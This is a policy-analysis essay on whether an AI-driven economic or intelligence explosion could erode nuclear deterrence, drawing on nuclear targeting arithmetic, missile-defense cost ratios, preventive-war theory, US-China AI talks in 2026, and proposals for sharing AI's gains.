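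A country hiding its submarines can also jam enemy sensors or mislead them with recordings of submarines. Russia and China keep their submarines close to home to protect them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But Winter-Levy also notes that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The United States never came close to finding all of them at once, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt.

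Mobile launchers are trucks that carry missiles along roads and hide in tunnels or under bridges. AI is better suited to finding them, because the United States already collects more satellite images than its analysts can study. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that finding a truck is not enough to destroy it, because it moves while the attacker passes on its location and launches a weapon.

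A long-range missile takes half an hour to arrive. In that time, a truck carrying a missile launcher at 60 kilometers an hour could go anywhere within 30 kilometers, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. A 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within roughly three kilometers, so covering the area would take about 100 warheads, and the whole American stockpile could cover only 37 launchers. If the missile came from a nearby submarine and arrived in ten minutes, about 11 warheads per launcher would be enough. A weapon that could follow the truck would need only one. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoy trucks, nets over roads and faster driving, since doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area the attacker has to cover.

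Silos cannot move, so destroying them depends on accuracy. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is approximately

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and C is the distance within which half of the warheads land. If both are 200 meters, the chance is 50 percent. Halving C raises it to 94 percent. A bigger bomb would need eight times the explosive power to do the same, because R grows only with the cube root of the yield.

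The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that American weapons had become accurate enough to destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces in a surprise attack. In 2017 they added that better sensors were making mobile weapons easier to find. Their work is the best evidence that a country's ability to retaliate can erode without anyone announcing it. However, Russia has since replaced most of its Soviet-era missiles and submarines, and no American president tried to use the advantage that Lieber and Press described.

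### Blocking the order or the missiles

Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and aircraft, many of which duplicate one another. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to disrupt such a system, and the hardest to judge. An attacker would probably need lasting access to the rival's network, and the rival might discover this access and treat it as the start of a war. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real target.

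Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions in case the government no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its leaders stopped responding.

Missile defense has to find and hit warheads traveling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour. AI could better predict their paths and might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but rivals would hide or falsify the test data needed to train it. SIPRI puts the cost of Golden Dome, the planned American system, at $1.2 trillion. Winter-Levy mentions plans costing $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival could also avoid missile defenses by using other weapons, such as the nuclear-armed torpedo Russia is developing,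 which it says can travel thousands of miles.

### Would AI make disarming a rival affordable?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that high costs have protected nuclear arsenals more than physical limits have. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leader to develop and produce, while its rivals' costs stayed the same. The leader could then build several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers, lasers would search the upper 200 meters of the sea in clear weather, and underwater drones would track the submarines detected. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived. He adds that very accurate warheads could be small enough to kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken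 the taboo against using them.

He measures the contest by the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a dollar of the other's spending. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defense loses. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, defense wins. But that is a hundredfold drop, and he predicts only a tenfold one, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough to stop each missile.

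Pimpale's own data suggest that even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and development account for 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration for another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would require cutting the cost of making and launching the rockets by 70 to 80 percent as well. Pimpale replies that much of that work is also done at desks, and that the price of many components mostly reflects engineering and testing.

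Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take roughly 16,000 interceptors. Pimpale's tens of thousands could therefore handle a few dozen missiles from one region. That might be enough for the missiles left after a nearly perfect first strike, but not after a mediocre one.

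### What a larger economy adds

Pimpale's argument is about technology making each interceptor cheaper, whereas growth lets the leader buy more of them at the same price. To see how much that helps, suppose the follower has a $20 trillion economy, about the size of China's, and builds 1,000 single-warhead missiles.

The Pentagon's 2024 estimate for its new Sentinel missile comes to about $214 million per missile, including silos and launch centers. Kristensen and Korda report that the program is about 81 percent over its original budget, so the follower could probably build missiles for less. The Pentagon's existing long-range interceptors cost about $75 million each and have hit their targets in just over half of tests. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting and failures are independent, firing 12 at every warhead gives a 93 percent chance of stopping all 1,000. The table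 also assumes that a convincing decoy costs $1 million and draws as many shots as a real warhead.

| Follower's force | Follower's cost | Leader's cost | Share of leader's yearly output, economies equal | Leader's economy 10 times larger | Leader's economy 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 missiles | $214 billion | $0.9 trillion | 4.5% | 0.45% | 0.045% |
| The same, with 9 decoys each | $223 billion | $9 trillion | 45% | 4.5% | 0.45% |
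| The same, with 50 decoys each | $264 billion | $46 trillion | 230% | 23% | 2.3% |

Without decoys, a leader with ten times the follower's output could easily afford the defense even though it costs four times as much as the missiles. Growth can therefore overcome a bad cost-exchange ratio. Pimpale doesn't consider this, and it makes his conclusion easier to reach. A tenfold lead in output helps the leader's budget as much as a tenfold fall in interceptor prices, and a leader with both would be in the last column.

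Decoys reverse the result. Each one costs the follower $1 million and makes the leader spend $900 million on interceptors. The leader's economy would have to be 900 times larger for the two sides to spend equal shares of their income. A leader with a tenfold lead could still afford the third row by spreading its cost over ten years, at 2.3 percent of output a year. But by then the follower could have added another 50 decoys to each missile for a quarter of one percent of its yearly output.

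The contest depends mostly on whether AI can tell a decoy from a warhead. If it can, the leader faces the cost in the first row and can easily pay it. If it cannot, even a hundredfold economic lead may not be enough. The leader could also reduce the cost by destroying most of the missiles on the ground, but it would then depend on finding them.

Spending more on interceptors also cannot protect against a flaw they all share. The calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently. If a new kind of decoy fooled one, it would probably fool all of them, so firing twelve would work no better than firing one, and the leading country would discover this only during a war.

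### How sure would the leader have to be?

Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the leader has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 percent, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani doubts that a president would act on an AI system's estimates of where every Chinese weapon was, because nobody could test them beforehand. The United States also refrained from attacking the Soviet Union when no other country had nuclear weapons.

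Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been part of American policy, don't think the leader would need certainty, because they see a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They think a leader that could destroy 95 percent of a rival's weapons could make more credible threats, even if it never attacked. Most academic specialists reply that the remaining weapons would do intolerable harm. This disagreement matters a lot for the growth view, because growth is much better at reducing the number of surviving weapons than at eliminating them.

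Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. Winter-Levy says the threat to deterrence depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. He thinks better analysis of intelligence already collected is especially dangerous because rivals might not notice it, whereas they would notice sensors spread throughout the ocean. Kokotajlo's kind of intelligence explosion would therefore threaten deterrence more than Binder's factories would, at least at first.

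Rivals may react before deterrence has weakened. Horowitz argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than the United States because they feel more vulnerable. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A frightened government might replace such officers with software to respond faster.

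Some Chinese military researchers already worry that American AI could threaten China's nuclear missiles. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, published in November. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds. The studies are evidence of fear in China, but they don't show that AI can already find China's missiles.

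*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes what a desperate follower might do. It could let more officers launch weapons, or build a "dead hand" that fired automatically unless someone kept stopping it. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. No missile defense could stop that, but the threat would be hard to believe, and climate scientists disagree about how severe the winter would be. These measures would all make an accidental war more likely.

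An agreement could reduce the danger. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Business Standard's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy', says Trump* (2026). They did not agree to limit any weapons. Pimpale doubts that a leader would accept limits on satellites or interceptors, because only the follower would gain.

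### What nuclear weapons do not protect

Goldstein and Salib expect that if deterrence survives, the country that loses the AI race will still be able to defend its own territory but will no longer be able to police the world. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's fate was not worth a nuclear war to Americans. An AI leader could win wars of this kind with more and better drones. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea if China led in AI.

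Countries that rely on a nuclear ally would have more reason to doubt its protection if that ally were falling behind the leader. In the 1960s Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and France built its own bomb. SIPRI reports that several European governments are already discussing nuclear arrangements with France. If a growth lead pushed more countries to build nuclear weapons, there would be more that the leader could not safely invade.

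Nuclear weapons don't completely protect a country's own territory either. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and neither country used a nuclear weapon. A leading country with a huge conventional advantage might conclude that limited strikes were safe, and might eventually provoke a nuclear response.

Nuclear threats are least believable against peaceful gains. No government could credibly threaten a nuclear attack because foreign customers preferred the leader's cars, or because the leader had bought most of the world's copper. The same is true in space, where a leader could fill the best orbits, and perhaps later take the solar resources that Davidson describes, without crossing anyone's border.

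Dependence could build up in the same way. A follower might rent the leader's AI to run its hospitals, then its power grid, then its tax office. Each contract would make the follower richer, and none would be worth fighting a war over. If the leader later threatened to cut off access, the follower's nuclear weapons would help it no more than Britain's did at Suez. But a nuclear-armed follower can always refuse the leader's demands and accept poverty, as North Korea has done.

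### The Soviet Union kept its weapons

The Soviet Union still had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads when it ceased to exist in 1991. It had let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, and in 1990 it accepted that a united Germany would belong to NATO. West Germany agreed that year to provide about 15 billion marks in grants and credit to cover the withdrawal of Soviet troops. Nobody had attacked the Soviet Union, and its army was still the largest in Europe.

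Economic weakness was part of the reason the Soviet Union gave up its empire. By Maddison's estimates, the American economy was 2.3 times the size of the Soviet one in 1973 and 2.9 times in 1990. The Soviet Union was spending perhaps 15 percent of its output on its military to keep up, and the price of oil, its main export, collapsed in 1986. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that Soviet leaders gave up the empire largely because they could no longer afford it and were falling behind in technology. If they are right, a growth lead far smaller than Davidson's can make a nuclear rival retreat.

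But the lead had existed for decades, and earlier Soviet leaders had responded to it by sending tanks into Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Other scholars, such as Robert English, give more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev's ideas, especially his refusal to use force in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union itself broke up after a failed coup and a Ukrainian vote for independence. The United States had not planned this. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism." The case shows that nuclear weapons cannot save a state from internal decay, but it is weak evidence that the leading country can cause such a collapse on purpose.

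The Soviet collapse also gave Washington much less than control over Russia. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and the Baltic states in 2004, and Russia objected but could not prevent it. American officials had much influence in Moscow while Russia needed loans in the 1990s, but it faded as the Russian economy recovered. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, relying on its nuclear weapons to keep NATO's armies out.

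## Would rivals see the surge in time to respond?

If nuclear threats cannot stop a country from growing, its rivals have to catch up with it, slow it down or attack it while they still can. All of these take time to organize, so a rival's prospects depend on how early it notices the surge.

### What an outsider could observe

An intelligence explosion would happen inside data centers and leave few traces. A building full of chips looks the same from orbit whether the chips are answering customers' questions or designing better AI, and it uses about as much electricity either way. Rivals now learn a great deal from the AI companies themselves, which sell their models and publish figures such as the share of their code that AI writes. A government could order its companies to stop, but a sudden silence can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and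 British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

An industrial explosion would be much harder to hide. Satellites photograph construction sites, and infrared cameras can show the heat from power plants and cooling systems. Sytsma cites estimates that a data center takes 15 months to five and a half years to build, and a chip factory two and a half to six and a half years. A rival that watched construction sites would usually get more than a year's notice of new computing power.

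Binder's simulation of the transition suggests other signs besides rising prices for physical goods. Factories would go from making almost no robots to making tens of millions within a few years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, growing 19 percent a year. By comparison, China's electricity use grew 3.7 percent in the first ten months of 2026 from a year earlier. Trade records would also reveal the surge. When Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, economists reconstructed them from its partners' customs records.

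Outsiders can still misread what they see. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed most of the likely sites, intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. A nervous rival could likewise mistake an ordinary building boom for the start of explosive growth.

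### Slow statistics

The first estimate of American GDP for a quarter comes out about a month after the quarter ends, so on average it reflects output from two and a half months earlier. If output doubled every year, it would have grown another 16 percent by the time the estimate was published. The detailed tables that Binder used take much longer. They rely on a survey that the Census Bureau runs every five years, and the government then needs years to assemble the results, so the newest set covers 2017. A government can also stop publishing data, as China did with its youth unemployment rate for several months in 2023.

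GDP figures would look unremarkable at first. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year, and one of them adds an automated sector that initially produces 1 unit a year and doubles its output every year. Nothing else in either economy grows. The leader's output grows by less than 4 percent in the third year, and annual growth doesn't pass 20 percent until the sixth.

Sytsma suggests that governments watch how strong the feedback is, instead of tracking only AI abilities or the size of the lead. He names three indicators: how fast a country puts more AI to work, how heavily it reinvests its gains in hardware, and how much its AI improves through use. An outsider could estimate hardware spending from company accounts, construction and chip shipments. Improvement through use would be much harder to estimate, because only the company that runs the model knows how much it has improved.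 The list also leaves out the factor that mattered most in Sytsma's simulations, whether technology reinforces itself.

Even with good data, it is hard to tell a widening gap from a closing one. Suppose the leader's technology is 22 percent better than the follower's. Ignoring the other links in Sytsma's model, after a year it will be 25 percent better if the gap compounds at a rate of 0.1, and 20 percent better if the gap shrinks at the same rate. Economists' estimates of the size of China's economy differ by much more than the difference between those two outcomes.

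### From the first sign to the first response

Suppose the rival in the example notices the automated sector when the sector makes 10 units, three years and four months after it started. The rival needs three months to check the figures, a year to debate and decide, and another year before its measures take effect. By then the sector makes 48 units, and the leader produces 48 percent more than its rival.

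A government could plausibly make a decision within a year. The United States passed the law that created NASA less than ten months after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. But anyone with the right radio could hear Sputnik. Governments act more slowly on warnings that rest on expert judgment. Albert Einstein's letter about atomic bombs reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, and Roosevelt approved a major expansion of the research two years later.

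The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of its rival's when the rival's measures take effect, always 27 months after the rival notices the sector:

| Sector's output when the rival notices it | Sector doubles every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| 10 units | 1.22 | 1.48 | 3.3 |
| 50 units | 2.1 | 3.4 | 12 |

If the sector doubles every year, a rival that notices it at 2 units instead of 10 gains 28 months, about as much as the whole delay. So a government that watched machine tool orders might gain more than one that decided twice as fast.

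Catching up would be harder for the rival than reacting. Suppose it spends the last year of the 27-month delay, after deciding to respond, building its own automated factories with a fifth of its output. If each unit of yearly output needs three units of capital, and the new factories also double their output every year, the rival's automated sector makes about 10 units by the end of the year, while the leader's makes 48. The two sectors then grow at the same rate, and as they outgrow the old economies, the leader's total output approaches five times the rival's. If the rival invested 40 percent of its output, close to the share of income that the United States spent on the military in 1943, the ratio would fall to two and a half. The rival would also need equally good AI and enough chips to run it.

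### RAND's tests of late countermeasures

Sytsma tested what a follower could achieve if it waited longer. He took each simulation in which the leader became a hundred times richer, went back to the moment when it was five times richer, applied a package of countermeasures, and reran the rest of the 20 years. In the example above, the leader would become five times richer more than five years after its automated sector reached 10 units, so the test fits a very slow follower or a very fast surge.

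One package, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new hardware. The medium version lowers λx, the technology gap's effect on itself, by 0.04, weakens learning from use and the link from income to hardware by a fifth each, and makes hardware shortages more damaging. The other package, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures. Each package's weak version is half as strong as its medium version, and its strong version is one and a half times as strong.

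| Share of hundredfold gaps prevented within 20 years | Technology reinforces itself | Technology does not reinforce itself |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even when strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if technology reinforced itself and 6.9 years if it did not.

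The 92.8 percent comes from only about 80 simulations, because hundredfold gaps were rare without self-reinforcing technology. The 11.5 percent depends heavily on how strong Sytsma assumed denial would be. His strong version lowers λx by 0.06, but he sampled values up to 0.5, so technology kept reinforcing itself in most of these runs. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research would have prevented more of the gaps.

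Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this when technology reinforced itself. In those cases, strong denial prevented about 25 percent of the hundredfold gaps if it began early, twice as many as if it began at the fivefold mark. When technology did not reinforce itself, force mattered more than timing, since strong denial prevented three times as many gaps as weak denial and starting strong denial earlier added little.

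The test also assumes that the follower can withhold something the leader needs. In 2026 the United States leads and also controls most of what could be withheld. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and the new rules also cover data centers abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. China could withhold rare earths and gallium, which would slow American construction for a time. It could not cut the United States off from the machines that make advanced chips, because these come from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. Washington would have more to withhold if China took the lead, but less each year as China replaced foreign suppliers. Most other countries could not withhold anything important on their own. They would have to act together,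 and each would lose by refusing to trade with a partner five times richer.

### The temptation to strike early

A follower that could neither catch up nor deny the leader what it needed might consider force. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explained why a declining state might attack a rising one even though a war would leave both worse off. The rising state can promise to treat its rival well, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

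Suppose a leader and a follower dispute something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 in later years. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The follower has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, so it can expect 40 from fighting. If its chance falls to 45 percent next year, it could expect 30.5 from fighting then (45 percent of 90, minus 10), and the leader would have to leave it at least that much. If the leader also hands over this year's 10, the follower gets 40.5, so it has no reason to attack.

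If the follower's chance of winning falls to 10 percent next year, it will then have nothing to gain by fighting and can expect nothing from the leader. The most the leader can guarantee it is this year's 10, so the follower does better to attack now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the follower 45 over the years, since the leader would keep 55 instead of the 40 it could expect from a war, but the leader cannot commit itself to future payments.

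The danger of war comes from how fast strength shifts, and the growth view predicts an unusually fast shift. Nuclear weapons reduce this danger. In this example, attacking is never worth it if the follower's losses from a war would be 1,000 instead of 10. A nuclear-armed follower would have little reason to start a war over the leader's growth unless it feared for its survival or expected to lose its ability to retaliate.

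Germany's leaders faced a similar choice before 1914. Germany had overtaken Britain in manufacturing, but its generals worried about Russia, which planned to finish a large expansion of its army by 1917. Little of this was secret, and French investors had lent money for the railways that would carry Russian troops west. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, urged the foreign secretary to seek a war while Germany could still win it, according to the foreign secretary's later account. Historians disagree about how much this fear influenced Germany's decisions that July. If it did matter, Germany went to war partly because it feared Russia's growth, even though Germany was itself outgrowing Britain, its richest rival.

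### When the rival cannot be sure

In Powell's argument, the follower knows how fast its position will worsen. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider a state that can choose whether to arm and a rival that may not be able to see the choice. If the rival can see clearly and would lose less by attacking than by letting power shift, the state expects an attack and doesn't arm. If the rival would lose more by attacking, the state arms and the rival accepts it. War becomes possible when the shift would be large and the rival cannot see well, because the state might arm in secret and the rival might attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified by citing weapons programs that Iraq no longer had.

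They argue that an intelligence explosion is more likely than an industrial one to cause a war, because rivals can watch factories going up. But their argument concerns arms programs, which a state can often give up without losing much. A country that gave up an industrial explosion would lose an enormous amount of wealth, so it might go ahead even if it expected an attack.

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States alone had nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. John von Neumann, the mathematician whose growth theory Binder uses, was among the prominent people who favored attacking first. President Truman rejected the idea. The United States had few bombs in the first years, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would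 most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, and the United States learned of it days later, when an Air Force plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a response short of war that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that each great power can already wreck the others' most advanced AI projects, so none can safely make a bid for dominance. A rival would start by spying on a project. It could then use insiders to tamper with the work, or hack the training process so that the finished model performed badly. If this failed, it could attack cooling systems or nearby power plants, and finally bomb data centers. To keep such a contest from escalating, they want governments to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, and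 to build data centers far from cities.

The main objection to deterrence is that rivals cannot see what they are supposed to deter. An AI company that had just automated its own research would have the same buildings and the same electricity bill as the month before. If rivals waited for proof, the leader's AI might already be good enough to defend its networks, but if they acted on suspicion, they might attack a company that was only training a better chatbot. The leader also could not predict what would provoke an attack if its rivals didn't know themselves.

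Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to solve much of the problem of detecting a surge, which is reasonable while hundreds of employees know what a company is doing. Espionage will become less reliable if, as Kokotajlo expects, AI takes over the research and few people know anything worth leaking. Rivals could instead threaten to act if the leader crosses a visible limit, such as a maximum data center size. But they would then be threatening ordinary commercial construction, and better algorithms would let the leader do more without crossing the limit.

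Sabotage may also gain less time than its planners hope. Stuxnet, a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger nuclear program in secret.

Sabotage would be a poor tool against an industrial explosion, because a growing economy has thousands of factories, whereas a training run is a single target. If the leader's capacity doubles every year, destroying a tenth of it sets the leader back by less than two months. Saboteurs would have to destroy half of it every year to stop its growth, which would amount to a war. Sabotage would work better if all the factories depended on one chip plant or a single AI.

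### Growth without a provocation

A government that wanted to use force would also have to justify it to its allies and its own people, and economic growth breaks no treaty. International law doesn't limit how many factories a state may have. It doesn't limit weapons either unless the state has accepted a limit, as the International Court of Justice found in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States.

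Before 1914, Britain did not use force to stop Germany from overtaking it in manufacturing. Even Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official who distrusted Germany, wrote in 1907 that Britain had no reason to oppose its peaceful growth. The large battle fleet that Germany began building under naval laws of 1898 and 1900 did alarm the British government. Britain responded by building more battleships and settling its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. When Admiral John Fisher suggested destroying the German fleet in harbor, King Edward VII dismissed the idea as mad.

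A leader that wanted to outgrow the world could build few weapons until it was far ahead, which would avoid sending a signal like the German fleet. Rivals would see its output rise a little faster each year, with no obvious point at which to act. By the time it converted its factories to military production, the gap might be too large to close.

But the lack of a provocation restrains only violent responses. A government needs no pretext to subsidize its own AI industry, restrict exports, tax imports or buy more weapons. In 1987 the United States put tariffs of 100 percent on some Japanese electronics during a dispute over computer chips, when Japan's economy was growing by only about 4 percent a year. Rivals would probably take steps like these long before they agreed on what the surge meant. So although the timeline allows a year for a decision, rivals may need less time to decide on tariffs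 and subsidies, and more to decide on attacking a great power.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

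Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, leads the talks for the United States. In a speech on November 10, he said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one side might alert the other if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. For that to work, he says, each government would have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on what counts as serious. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert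 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News.

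These talks could help in a crisis, such as when one country mistakes an accident for an attack. They would do much less to warn a rival of a surge, because neither an economy that doubles in a year nor a laboratory whose AI has started to do most of the research is an incident. Comparing test methods might give each side a better idea of what the other's models can do, but only for models the other chose to discuss.

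Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September agreements may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation on AI is harder because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. The same belief may make a preventive attack less likely, since Powell argues that a state attacks only when it expects its position to become much worse.

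## What could a leader offer that other countries would accept?

Rivals that expect to stay secure have less reason to attack a leader, and smaller countries have less reason to change sides if they expect to be richer and still independent. To win their acceptance, a leader would have to offer them benefits now and convince them that the benefits would continue once it no longer needed these countries.

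### Keeping the lead or sharing the gains

Davidson expects technology to spread mostly through sales and publications, so a leader that sells its AI freely will probably lose its lead. Restricting access also keeps dangerous abilities, such as hacking, away from criminals and hostile governments. The United States learned from nuclear technology that sharing can spread dangerous abilities. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a program to help other countries use nuclear energy. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied its heavy water.

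A leader far ahead of other countries could make them much richer by sharing a small part of its output. If it produced ten times as much as a follower, it could give away 5 percent of its output, make the follower 50 percent richer, and still have more than six times as much. Countries that get nothing have strong reasons to build substitutes, buy from the leader's rival or hold back supplies the leader needs.

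But the follower would depend on the leader's goodwill for each year's payment, which is the commitment problem again. In Powell's example, the follower expects 40 from a war now, and the leader can guarantee it at most this year's 10. If the leader could also hand over an asset worth more than 30 that the leader could not take back, the follower would do better to accept the deal. The proposals for sharing AI differ mainly in what that asset might be.

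### A coalition that rewards its members

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, develop it quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries in return for their support, an offer Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace. Eventually even the coalition's adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same deal.

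The promise is most credible to members that make something the coalition cannot replace. The Netherlands could stop ASML from shipping or servicing its machines if Washington broke its word. A country that joins only to receive benefits cannot make such a threat. Its best protection is a second supplier, as India found with its Tarapur power station. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the station's fuel for 30 years. In 1978 Congress barred such exports to countries that would not open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, and a few years later France took over the supply. If the entente succeeded in isolating its rivals, countries in India's position would have no other supplier.

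China would find the offer hardest to believe, because it would have to give up competing first and then rely on a coalition that had just won military superiority over it. The allies might also fear that a smaller group would later shut them out.

### Money, shares and joint control

A simpler scheme would have AI companies share their profits. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. If world output were $100 trillion and a company had promised 20 percent of its profits above 1 percent of world output, it would owe $400 billion on a yearly profit of $3 trillion. Companies might sign while such profits seemed unlikely, because the promise would cost them little. But a court would have to enforce the promise against a company that had become richer than most governments,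 and the government that ran the court might prefer to tax the money itself.

Governments have a discouraging record of keeping promises to each other. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid. The United States never accepted it, and only four countries met it in 2024.

Other countries could instead own part of the leader's AI industry and earn dividends without asking for aid each year. But their shares would be only as safe as the leader's laws. Britain's government owned 44 percent of the Suez Canal Company when Egypt nationalized it in 1956. Egypt later compensated the shareholders, partly because it needed foreign loans, but a dominant country might not need anything from other countries. The leader would find it harder to take back assets on the owners' own soil, such as data centers and copies of the models. But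 these would go out of date, so they would protect a country for a few years at most unless it could maintain and improve them by itself.

Joint ownership can also come with votes. MacAskill and Hadshar have suggested Intelsat, the organization that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, as a model for a jointly governed AI project. When Intelsat began in 1964, an American company held 61 percent of the shares and votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40 percent of the votes. The technological leader gave up its majority partly because the founding agreement had set a date for new talks within a few years, and partly because the Europeans were learning to build satellites of their own. The United States was less generous with rockets, agreeing to launch a French and West German satellite only if the owners did not use it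 commercially. That condition helped persuade Europe to build the Ariane rocket.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent than Intelsat, because a voting majority in a satellite telephone network could not have led to dominance. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled nuclear energy. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

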